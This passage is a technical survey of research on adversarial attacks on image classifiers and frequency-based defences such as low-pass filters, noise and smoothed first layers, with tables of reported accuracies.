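| Test images | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass |
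|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 92.4% | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 90.6% | 50.2% | 58.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 41.9% | 60.0% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 60.0% | 42.1% | 47.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 57.2% | 40.3% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77.3% | 83.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% |

The filtered networks did better on blur, which mainly alters the high frequencies that the filter removes, but worse on fog and low contrast, which mainly alter the low frequencies the networks depend on. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training similarly improved accuracy on most kinds of blur but cut accuracy on fog from 90.0% to 72.6%. None of these corruptions was designed to fool a particular network, so the table doesn't show whether the filter helps against attacks.

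It does show that a network can learn to classify images without most of their fine detail if it is trained on filtered images. Adding a filter after training lowers accuracy much more. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) tested a CIFAR-10 network on low-pass filtered images. Its accuracy fell from 94.9% on unaltered images to 78.1% when the filter kept frequencies up to 11 cycles per image, and to 24.9% when the limit was 7. The CIFAR-10 filter in the table also stops at 7 cycles in each direction, but the network trained with it reached 92.4%. The two networks had different designs, and one filter was round while the other was square, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 67 points.

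### Three accounts of where perturbations lie

The frequencies that adversarial perturbations use depend on the dataset and on how the network was trained. Perturbations are mostly high-frequency for normally trained CIFAR-10 networks and low-frequency for adversarially trained networks, while on ImageNet, attacks work best in the middle frequencies. Many people who proposed preprocessing defences assumed that perturbations are high-frequency, which fits only the first of these results. That assumption also explains why blurring or JPEG compression often undoes a perturbation that wasn't designed to survive it.

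Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argued that whether perturbations are high- or low-frequency depends on the data set. During PGD attacks, they computed the gradient of the network's highest score with respect to the perturbation, took its cosine transform, and averaged the results over the validation images. For normally trained networks, the gradient was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, and at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller set with 200 classes. Adversarial training moved the CIFAR-10 gradient towards lower frequencies, while on the other two sets it only concentrated the gradient further in the low to middle frequencies.

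They checked this by restricting attacks to one frequency at a time. High-frequency attacks did the most damage to normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, and low-frequency attacks did the most damage to adversarially trained ones. On the other two data sets, adversarial training left the ranking of the frequencies much the same. The restriction was imperfect for ℓ∞ attacks, because taking the sign of the gradient adds some energy at other frequencies. The gradient measurements showed the same pattern with another network design, with ℓ2 attacks, and with shrunken ImageNet pictures. The small size of CIFAR-10 images therefore doesn't seem to explain why its results differ.

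The data sets also differ in how much their labels depend on each frequency. Maiya and colleagues divided the frequencies into four bands and randomly deleted some frequencies during training. Deleting 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy on normal images by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest band had almost no effect except on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with mostly low-frequency perturbations made ImageNet networks more robust, up to a point, but somewhat less accurate on normal images. On CIFAR-10, robustness soon began to fall as the weight on low frequencies rose. Anyone who tested filters mainly on CIFAR-10 would therefore have been misled about larger photographs.

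The data set can't be the whole story, though, because networks trained on the same images differ. Krishnamachari and colleagues argued that perturbations follow the sensitivities of the particular network under attack. They took the Fourier transform $F$ of the gradient with respect to the image, which gives the network's sensitivity to each frequency, and computed the share of its energy at each distance $k$ from zero frequency:

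$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} |F(u,v)|^2}$$

Let $r(u,v)$ be the distance of frequency $(u,v)$ from zero, rounded to a whole number. Normally trained networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, to middle frequencies on ImageNet, and to low frequencies on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Among ImageNet networks, InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies than the others. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three data sets. In each case examined, the spectrum of PGD perturbations closely resembled the network's sensitivity across frequencies.

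They also changed the sensitivity by adding a term to the training loss that penalised gradient energy outside a chosen frequency band. When they trained a network to be sensitive mainly to middle frequencies, PGD perturbations against it also moved to the middle frequencies. This is the best evidence for their account, because the training images stayed the same. The account also explains the differences between data sets, since training data help shape a network's sensitivity.

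PGD builds its perturbation from the gradient, so the two should have similar spectra almost by construction. This similarity doesn't explain why a network becomes sensitive to some frequencies rather than others, and an attack that doesn't follow the pixel gradient may have a different spectrum.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to combine, instead of sliding small kernels over the pixels as a convolutional network does. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs by attacking images with PGD at 8/255 and then low-pass filtering them, with cut-offs from very low to the full range of frequencies. The attacks did not account for the filter.

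With four normally trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the attacked images first rose as the filter let more through, because more of the picture reached the network. Accuracy peaked at around 40% and then fell to 0% as the filter let in the rest of the perturbation. At low cut-offs, the networks did about equally badly on attacked and unaltered images. With three vision transformers, accuracy at low cut-offs was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on unaltered ones, and the gap grew quickly as the cut-off rose. The pattern was similar on two other data sets and with three other attacks.

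Chen and colleagues concluded that attacks on convolutional networks work through middle and high frequencies, while attacks on transformers work through low and middle ones. Part of this contrast may come from the method. A convolutional network that sees only the lowest frequencies can be close to guessing even on unaltered images, so an attack can't reduce its accuracy much further. If transformers cope better with heavy blurring, the drop in accuracy caused by an attack would show up at lower frequencies for that reason alone.

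Their frequency-swapping experiment avoids this problem. They kept the low frequencies of an attacked image and took the high frequencies from the original. Since the Fourier transform is linear, the result is the complete original image plus the low-frequency part of the perturbation. As they raised the cut-off between the two, accuracy fell from its level on clean images to its level on fully attacked ones. The drop came from the middle and high frequencies of the perturbation for a normally trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and from the low and middle frequencies for an adversarially trained one. They ran this test only on ResNet-18, not on transformers.

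Other measurements of transformers differ from those of Chen and colleagues. The ImageNet transformer that Krishnamachari and colleagues tested was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that PGD perturbations against a normally trained ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than those against its CIFAR-10 counterpart, and had a strong middle-frequency component. Chen and colleagues used only small images, so the data may explain some of the difference. It seems too early to say that transformers in general are vulnerable at low frequencies.

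Chen and colleagues also recommend filtering out middle and high frequencies to make convolutional networks less vulnerable, but their results give only modest support for this. Even with the best cut-off and an attacker who ignored the filter, the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified about 60% of the attacked images.

Results for newer models that combine images and text are also mixed. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP's gradients extend well into the middle and high frequencies. Perturbations confined to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency ones did at 2/255, and they left visible ripples. But *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports that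 low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise caused comparable instability. Removing either low or high frequencies also caused failures.

### What a spectrum can show

A perturbation's spectrum shows where one attack put its energy, but other successful attacks may use different frequencies, because an attack normally uses the most efficient directions available and leaves the others untried. Yin and colleagues noted in 2019 that the statistics of adversarial perturbations depend on how the attacker constructs them. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) provides an extreme example, an attack that changes the compressed code from which a generative model generates the image instead of changing pixels directly. Its perturbations had most of their energy close to zero frequency, while those of the pixel-based attacks in the same comparison reached much higher frequencies.

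Energy shares also understate how much an attacker can do with little-used frequencies. With a linear classifier, confining a perturbation of fixed ℓ2 size to one band multiplies its maximum effect by the square root of that band's share of the energy in the best ℓ2 perturbation. If 96% of the energy were above a filter's cut-off, a perturbation five times as large, confined to the pass band, would change the score just as much. By the same rule, the eightfold difference in CLIP would correspond to less than 2% of the energy lying in the low band.

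Two perturbations with the same average spectrum can affect a network very differently. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise whose average energy at each frequency matched that of fog. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The average spectrum leaves out some of fog's structure, such as how the waves line up to form patches.

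In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether moving a network's sensitivity to a different frequency band makes it more robust. They started with networks trained to classify images while also matching human brain activity recorded in one of seven visual areas. Networks matched to later stages of visual processing were more robust to PGD. Across these networks and the comparison networks, robustness rose with the share of energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image in the perturbations that fooled each network (rank correlation 0.98). The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for those between 56 and 112.

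To test whether those shifts had caused the robustness, Shao and colleagues produced them by other means. They trained new networks on sets of images, 30% or 50% of which had only one band intact. They scrambled the positions of the waves in the other bands, which preserves the energy but destroys the picture. Measurements of the perturbations confirmed that the networks relied more on the intended band. But the networks pushed towards 28 to 56 cycles were less robust than normally trained ones, and a stronger push reduced their robustness further. Pushing networks towards both that band and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness.

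Pushing towards low frequencies alone helped slightly at best, even though it changed the spectra far more than matching brain activity had. Filtering the training images instead of scrambling the unwanted bands produced no gain in robustness, even with the low-frequency images.

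## What trained first layers do to image frequencies

Adding a filter in front of a convolutional network would be redundant if training already produced the filters the network needs. The network's first layer has dozens of learned kernels, which can reproduce the effect of a small blur almost exactly. Researchers have tested whether training produces the needed filters by examining the kernels of trained networks and by replacing them.

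### Edge detectors and colour blobs

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, catalogued the units in the early layers of an ImageNet network. In every vision model they had looked at, the first layer consisted mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. A Gabor filter is a short piece of a wave that fades out with distance from its centre:

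$$g(x,y) = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\cos(\omega x)$$

This filter responds to vertical edges and stripes, and others have waves at other angles. Its gain peaks at frequency $\omega$ and falls on both sides. If the wave repeats every four pixels, the filter passes frequencies around 56 cycles per image in a photograph 224 pixels wide and mostly blocks smooth shading.

A colour-contrast detector gives positive weights to one colour and negative weights to roughly its opposite, as with blue and yellow. Some of these detectors look like plain blobs because their weights change little from pixel to pixel, so they pass broad areas of colour and blur fine colour detail.

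A bank of kernels can preserve the whole image even though each kernel discards much of it. For example, the blur [1, 2, 1]/4 and the detail detector [−1, 2, −1]/4 have gains of $(1+\cos\omega)/2$ and $(1-\cos\omega)/2$. These add up to 1 at every frequency, so adding the two outputs gives back the original pixels. A first layer with both kernels therefore passes all the fine detail to the next layer, even though one of the kernels is a low-pass filter.

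The ReLU units that follow set negative outputs to zero, which could lose information. But Olah and colleagues noticed that Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights. If one filter outputs $z$, its partner outputs $-z$, and the next layer can recover $z$ as $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)$. A typical first layer for ImageNet also has plenty of room for fine detail. Its 64 kernels move two pixels at a time and turn 150,528 input values into 802,816 outputs.

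An added low-pass filter is not redundant because it removes high frequencies before they reach the network, whereas the first layer's kernels can block them in one channel and pass them in another.

Measurements suggest that the early layers of ordinary networks pass high frequencies. Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, took the cosine transform of the kernels in two ImageNet networks, EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. The early layers used all frequencies about equally or leaned towards high ones. The deep layers strongly favoured low frequencies, but they smooth features already computed from the image's fine detail, which is not the same as smoothing the image.

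In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) measured responses instead of weights. They showed Gabor patterns of ten frequencies to two ImageNet networks and recorded the preferred frequency of each unit in the layer that best predicted the activity of cells in a macaque's primary visual cortex. Many units preferred the finest patterns, at about 56 cycles per image, while relatively few of the macaque's cells do. Adversarially trained versions of the networks had fewer such units, but still many.

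### First layers after adversarial training

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) made the largest comparison of normally and adversarially trained kernels in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*. They collected 71 models from RobustBench, with 13 network designs and about 616 million 3 × 3 kernels. The models were trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. They also obtained a normally trained network for each design.

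They compared the shapes of the kernels by splitting each into nine principal components and measuring how far the distributions of the coefficients differed. Three further measures described each layer:

- Sparsity: the share of kernels whose weights are all close to zero.
- Variance entropy: how evenly the variation among kernels spreads over the nine components.
- Orthogonality: how little the layer's filters duplicate one another.

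Adversarially trained models had more varied kernels than ordinary models, with fewer near zero and less duplication. One component accounted for 67% of the variation among ordinary models' kernels but only 39% among those of adversarially trained models. The kernels of the two types of model differed most in the first layer and the deepest layers. The gap was large on CIFAR-10, smaller on CIFAR-100 and almost absent on ImageNet, though the ImageNet models were also smaller and less robust.

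In almost all the adversarially trained models, many first-layer kernels computed a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values at a single pixel. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that such a kernel and the ReLU after it act as a threshold. Suppose a unit outputs a pixel's brightness minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, can raise a pixel from 0.40 to 0.43, but the output stays at zero. The unit removes this perturbation even if the attacker knows about the threshold. But a perturbation to a pixel at 0.60 passes through in full.

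To check this, they plotted the outputs of some of these kernels for an image and its attacked version. The perturbation disappeared from some regions, such as the cat or the background. This supports partial removal, but it is a visual check on one network and doesn't measure how much of the model's robustness comes from the thresholds. The first-layer results cover only the CIFAR models, because the study left out the larger first-layer kernels of the ImageNet networks.

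A kernel that covers one pixel has the same gain at every spatial frequency, so these thresholds are not low-pass filters. What they remove depends on brightness and colour, not on how fine the detail is.

Other studies describe smoother first layers. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that neighbouring weights were more alike after adversarial training, though this is hard to judge in a 3 × 3 kernel. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) reports less high-frequency content in the 16 first-layer kernels of an adversarially trained network. But that study applied the Fourier transform to each kernel's 27 weights as a single list, in which neighbours can belong to different rows or colours, so the result only roughly measures spatial frequency.

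Lukasik and colleagues also found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 moved the first few layers of EfficientNet-B0 towards low frequencies early in training, but they saw no clear change in the deeper layers. Yet they argue that smooth kernels are not typical of modern models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, because threshold kernels are "hardly smooth". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the result may depend on the network.

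### Why small kernels lean towards fine detail

Ortega Caro and colleagues begin their explanation of the high-frequency lean with the Fourier uncertainty principle. A bell-shaped kernel with a spread of $\sigma$ pixels has a bell-shaped gain with a spread of $1/\sigma$, so halving the kernel's width doubles the width of its frequency band. No other shape gives a better trade-off between the two widths. In the extreme case, a single-pixel kernel responds to every frequency equally.

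The principle limits how selective a small kernel can be, but doesn't force it to favour high frequencies. For example, the blur [1, 2, 1]/4 is only three pixels wide and removes the finest wave completely. The group's journal article, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), therefore also relies on a theorem that, in trained linear networks, smaller kernels shift the energy of the overall weights towards high frequencies. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary networks, so the evidence for them is experimental.

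Caro and colleagues trained networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with kernels from 3 to 32 pixels wide, the full width of the image. As the kernels widened, the share of high-frequency energy fell in both the weights and the perturbations that fooled the network. The effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

They also tested "locally connected" networks, whose kernels are just as small but have separate weights at each position. These networks were less biased towards high frequencies. In the hidden-signal experiment described earlier, a three-layer linear locally connected network reached only 54.7% accuracy with a high-frequency signal, far less than the convolutional one. The bias evidently depends on reusing the same kernel across the image as well as on the kernel being small.

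The data also matter. The pattern did not hold on MNIST, where fine detail says little about which digit an image shows.

On ImageNet, perturbations against purely convolutional networks had the most high-frequency energy, those against hybrids of convolutional networks and vision transformers had less, and those against vision transformers had the least. Among transformers, perturbations against models with larger patches had lower frequencies. The difference between convolutional networks and transformers agrees with what Chen and colleagues found on small images.

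None of these choices protected a network from attack. Ortega Caro and colleagues ran PGD on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks, and the attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for each network. Because all the success rates were so close to 100%, the test can't show whether some designs needed larger perturbations than others.

### Replacing the first layer

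In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) measured more directly how much the first layer contributes to robustness. They replaced that layer with the block cosine transform that JPEG uses, which gives 64 coefficients for each 8 × 8 block, or 192 over three colour channels. This is the same as a convolution with 192 fixed kernels and a stride of eight pixels.

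For comparison, they trained a network with the same design but 192 learned kernels of the same size. They also built mixtures, either by taking a weighted average of the fixed and learned kernels or by swapping in only some of the fixed ones. The table shows accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, under PGD attacks on the pixels. The attacker had full access to the network, including its first layer.

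| First layer | Unaltered | About 0.8/255 | About 2.6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 192 kernels learned | 79.6% | 47.2% | 5.8% |
| Equal blend of fixed and learned | 78.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% |
| 3 lowest-frequency kernels fixed | 79.4% | 65.8% | 26.4% |
| Lowest-frequency quarter fixed | 78.6% | 66.0% | 30.8% |
| Highest-frequency quarter fixed | not given | 54.4% | 10.1% |
| All 192 kernels fixed | 80.8% | 67.2% | 31.2% |

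Fixing just three kernels, each averaging one colour over a block, produced about four fifths of the total gain at the larger budget. Training could have produced these kernels, since they are among the simplest possible. But they barely changed accuracy on unaltered images (79.4% against 79.6%), so ordinary training did little to favour them.

When images were reduced to their block averages, accuracy was 54.6% for the network with fixed kernels and 49% for the one with learned kernels. When only the averages were removed, accuracy was 25.8% with fixed kernels and 42.9% with learned ones. Training without guidance had evidently made the network rely more on fine detail.

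An earlier experiment on a different kind of robustness suggests the same. *Exploring Frequency Domain Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) constrained the proportions of low-, medium- and high-frequency kernels in the first layer. This barely affected accuracy on normal images but had a relatively large effect on corrupted ones. Early layers do filter the image, but ordinary training selects their filters for accuracy on normal images, and very different filters can be about equally accurate.

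The gains in the table somewhat overstate the benefit of the cosine transform because they are measured against the network with learned 8 × 8 kernels, which was unusually fragile. A standard ResNet-18 kept 57.6% and 14.4% accuracy at the two budgets, so the cosine transform's gain at the larger budget was about 17 points over a normal network, compared with 25 over the learned-kernel network. Both budgets are also far below the 8/255 and 4/255 used on RobustBench. When the attack changed the cosine coefficients directly, accuracy usually fell to near zero, though that attack could change pixels by as much as 31/255.

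### What the weights leave open

The block cosine transform turns each block's 192 numbers into 192 coefficients from which the block can be rebuilt exactly, so it removes no information. It also leaves the ℓ2 size of any perturbation unchanged. The extra robustness must therefore come from what the later layers learned to do with the coefficients. Liao and colleagues' measurements fit this. An attacked image and its original produced almost the same output at the first layer, but their outputs became less similar in later layers. The final similarity was 0.89 with the fixed kernels and 0.63 with the learned ones, where 1 means that the outputs point in the same direction.

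Inspecting the first layer's weights would not have revealed this difference. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* describes the same difficulty in an existing method for assigning vulnerability to layers. The method measures how far an attacker must move two images before a layer gives identical outputs for both. It rates any layer that maps different images to different outputs as perfectly robust, because later layers could in principle undo whatever that layer did.

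The weights also can't show what causes robustness. Adversarially trained networks may be robust because their first layers favor lower frequencies, or some other change may cause both the lower frequencies and the robustness. Shao and colleagues found that pushing networks towards low frequencies made them only slightly more robust, which suggests that the shift is mostly a by-product.

Retraining experiments give better evidence about cause. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) reset some of a trained network's layers and retrained only those, with or without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, networks resisted PGD only if their early layers had adversarial training. Retraining the first two of six modules without adversarial examples removed an adversarially trained network's robustness but had little effect on its clean accuracy.

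The first layer of a ResNet-18 gave the largest gain, but gains continued through the first seven layers. On ImageNet, the middle layers also mattered. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* reports that every layer contributes and that earlier ones contribute more. A filter in front of a network can therefore replace at most some of the changes that adversarial training makes inside it.

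## Experiments that train a network with a filter built in

Yin and colleagues trained networks behind a low-pass filter and found that a classifier can adapt to the loss of fine detail. Training with a filter therefore reduces accuracy less than adding one after training.

But the training can also make the network rely on new cues that an attacker can easily change. A network that can no longer tell cats from dogs by their fur may come to depend on slight differences in shading it could previously ignore. The filter doesn't protect those differences because they lie in its pass band.

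### A blur in front of the network

*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes networks that were trained on low-pass filtered images and that filter each new image before classifying it. Perturbations against an ordinary network had a roughly even spread of frequencies, while those against a strongly filtered network were mostly low-frequency. Part of this shift is automatic, because the filter also removes high frequencies from the attacker's gradient. Perturbations transferred less well as the filter got stronger. The filtered networks may have relied on different cues, or the filter may have removed part of each perturbation.

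Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, mainly studied changes to a network's inner layers, but in one comparison they tested a plain blur. They trained networks on images blurred with [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]/16, which is the [1, 2, 1]/4 blur applied twice, and attacked the blur and network together with 20 steps of PGD.

On CIFAR-10, the blur lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 93.6% to 90.8%. It raised robust accuracy from 11.7% to 29.7% at 2/255 and from 0.4% to 4.0% at 4/255, but at 8/255 robust accuracy was near zero with or without the blur. On TinyImageNet, the blur made little difference even at 2/255, where the ResNet-50's robust accuracy was 4.2% with it and 4.0% without. This fits the measurements by Maiya and colleagues, who found that ordinary networks are most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and to lower ones on TinyImageNet.

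### Filtering only some of the training images

Another approach is to show the network filtered images during training and then remove the filter, in the hope that it learns to rely on broad shapes. In May 2026, Shao and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 and 50 ImageNet classes. They filtered 30% or 50% of the training images in one of four ways:

- keeping only 28 to 56 cycles per image, the band that people seem to need most for recognising objects
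- keeping only frequencies below 3.5 cycles
- applying a Gaussian blur with a spread of 1.5 pixels
- applying Gaussian blurs of several different widths

The test images were never filtered. Each version was trained five times and attacked with PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. None of the filters improved robustness.

Shao and colleagues suggest that filtering removes a cue from some images without discouraging the network from using it in the others. Their measurements fit this explanation. Keeping only 28 to 56 cycles barely changed which frequencies the networks relied on, and keeping only the lowest frequencies mostly increased reliance on bands outside the intended one. Scrambling a band, the method described earlier, leaves misleading content in it, and this shifted the networks' reliance much more.

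The attacker in this experiment could use every frequency, so it doesn't test a filter that stays in place. Shao and colleagues mention earlier work in which a fixed low-pass layer improved robustness, but they caution that such a layer also changes the gradients used in training and in attacks, so the cause of the improvement is hard to identify. With a plain linear blur, though, PGD still computes the exact gradient, so the small gains on CIFAR-10 are probably real.

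### Adding noise before the filter

A month later, Stalder and colleagues reported much larger gains from combining a filter with random noise, applying both during training and testing. In their theory, the two should complement each other. A filter fails if the region of misclassified images comes very close to the original. Noise moves the perturbed image in a random direction, which takes it out of a thin region but not a thick one. To defeat both, a region must therefore be close to the original and thick.

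The noise has a variance of 0.032, so it typically changes each value by about 46/255, nearly six times the attacker's ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Ten passes of a bilateral filter then smooth the result. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this budget for EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network.

| Preprocessing | Unaltered | 10-step attack, one noise draw per step | 50-step attack, two draws per step |
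|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |

Under the 10-step attack, the gains from noise alone and the filter alone added up to about 26 percentage points, while noise followed by the filter gained 36. Under the 50-step attack, the figures were about 13 and 19. The combination also gained more than the sum of the separate gains under two of the three other attacks.

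The two methods may still stop the same kinds of attack. Suppose the filter makes an attacker use a perturbation 30% larger on every image. An ordinary network that failed at 1/255 would then fail at 1.3/255, and its accuracy at 8/255 would still be zero. But if noise had already raised the size needed to 7/255 for many images, the filter would raise it to 9.1/255, and accuracy at 8/255 would jump.

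The size of the gains is also uncertain, because an attacker facing random noise does better by averaging over many draws of the noise, and the stronger attack in the table averages only two. Even so, that attack, which also takes more steps, roughly halved the accuracy of the combined defence. More draws would probably lower the accuracy further.

Stalder and colleagues also built an attack for their own preprocessor. It leaves out the noise and attacks the image after bilateral filtering alone, which they treat as the preprocessor's average output. That would be exact if the filter were linear, but a bilateral filter isn't. The attack also seems weak. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, an undefended network, which had no noise to get around, was 16.1% accurate under this attack and 10.9% accurate under the standard 10-step attack.

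On that subset, the combination was no better than noise alone. At 4/255 under the 10-step attack, noise alone gave 38.2% and noise plus filter 37.9%. With two draws, the figures were 36.1% and 37.1%. Stalder and colleagues think each method may already have been close to the maximum possible gain. The evidence that the combination gains more than the sum of the two methods' separate gains comes only from CIFAR-10.

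Stalder and colleagues also added the preprocessor to adversarially trained networks. For one mid-sized network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 61.6% to 68.6%, but only to 63.7% under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise. Their largest network scored 74.3% under the first attack and 73.0% under the second. Bartoldson and colleagues' network of the same design, trained on three times as much synthetic data, scored 71.4% without a preprocessor and had a higher clean accuracy, 93.0% against 90.1%. Stalder and colleagues suspect that gradient masking explains part of the gain at larger budgets, where the preprocessor helped less against their own attack. A gain of a few points at the standard budget looks plausible, but it needs testing with many more draws of the noise.

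### Smoothing the first layer's output

In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) moved the filter inside the network to defend against Robust Physical Perturbations, an attack that designs black and white stickers to make a classifier mistake a stop sign for another sign. The stickers have to work from different distances and angles, and the attacker can change only the area they cover.

A sticker is a solid patch rather than fine noise, and the frequency spectrum of a stop sign looked much the same with and without stickers. But the output of the network's first layer had sharp spikes where the stickers were, so Raju and Lipasti compared blurring the image with blurring this output. The attack did not account for the blur, because they designed the stickers to fool the unfiltered network.

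| Filter | Accuracy on the unaltered stop signs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| 3 × 3 blur of the image | 100% | 87.5% |
| 5 × 5 blur of the image | 100% | 67.5% |
| 3 × 3 blur of the first layer's output | 100% | 65% |
| 5 × 5 blur of the first layer's output | 87.5% | 17.5% |

The difference can't come from the blur and the convolution alone, because their order matters only at the edges of the image. The ReLU makes the order matter everywhere, because a blur placed after it averages only values that are zero or positive. The kernel's step size may matter too. If the first layer's kernel moves two pixels at a time, a 5 × 5 blur of that layer's output covers about twice the width that it would if applied directly to the image.

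To recover the lost accuracy, Raju and Lipasti dropped the fixed blur and trained the first layer to give smoother outputs. They added a penalty to the training loss, the total variation of each output map $F$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(F) = \sum_{i,j} |F_{i+1,j}-F_{i,j}| + |F_{i,j+1}-F_{i,j}|$$

A row with the values 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 has a total variation of 10, because it rises by 5 and then falls by 5. A rise from 0 to 5 counts as 5 whether sudden or gradual. The penalty therefore discourages isolated spikes without blurring edges. Accuracy on the test set of road signs fell from 91% to 85.6%.

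With full access to the trained network, the attacker tried to get the stop signs classified as each of the 17 other signs. For the easiest target, the success rate was 90% against the ordinary network and 17.5% against the smoothed one. Raju and Lipasti also tried an adaptive attack, adding the total variation penalty to the attacker's objective to find stickers that produce smooth outputs. This raised the success rate only to 20%.

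Their other defences did worse against adaptive attacks. With a penalty on the difference between each output map and its moving average, the attack success rate rose from 10% to 47.5%. With a 5 × 5 filter layer that training pushed towards a blur, the rate rose from 47.5% to 75% when the attacker used low-frequency stickers.

The adaptive attack on the total variation network may have been too weak. The extra term gives the attacker another goal, which can make the network harder to fool. The attack's changes averaged about 4% of the image's ℓ2 size, compared with 22% in the earlier attack, so stickers that changed the image more might have succeeded more often.

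The test was also narrow. It used 40 images, all of stop signs, so the difference between 17.5% and 20% is a single image, and the network had only three convolutional layers and 18 classes. When Raju and Lipasti let PGD change any pixel by up to 8/255, it succeeded on every image against every version of the defence. They concluded that defences should target restricted kinds of attack, and their results support smoothing only against such attacks.

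### A wider first layer with max-pooling

*First Line of Defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, 2025) replaces a network's first layer with an "adversarial noise filter". The filter has 256 kernels of 15 × 15 pixels, compared with the usual 16 to 64 kernels of 3 × 3. It then applies max-pooling, which replaces each output value with the largest in its 5 × 5 neighbourhood. The network is trained normally, without adversarial examples. The table compares networks with an ordinary first layer and with the new one, at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255.

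| Network and data | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% → 83.1% | 42.9% → 59.6% | 27.0% → 60.0% | 12.4% → 55.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% → 87.1% | 53.1% → 65.0% | 52.2% → 66.2% | 42.2% → 62.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% → 80.4% | 60.6% → 62.3% | 54.9% → 63.1% | 43.8% → 60.4% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 65.3% → 54.9% | 12.3% → 26.8% | 3.8% → 26.4% | 1.0% → 21.6% |
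| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 69.7% → 61.0% | 34.1% → 35.6% | 31.8% → 35.2% | 24.1% → 28.1% |

Suresh and colleagues also tested each change separately on the ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. Larger kernels raised accuracy under PGD from 27% to 46%, max-pooling raised it to 45%, and more kernels added less than three points. Max-pooling lowered clean accuracy by three points, compared with almost six for larger kernels.

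Much of the benefit therefore comes from max-pooling, which isn't a low-pass filter. If the largest value in a neighbourhood is 5 and the next is 3, small changes to the other values don't affect the output. But if an attacker raises the largest value, max-pooling copies the increase to every position nearby.

Suresh and colleagues also measured how much an attack changed the network's internal values, and found much smaller changes with the new layer. But their measure divides the change by the brightness of the input image rather than by the size of the internal values, so a layer that only shrinks its outputs would score well without filtering anything.

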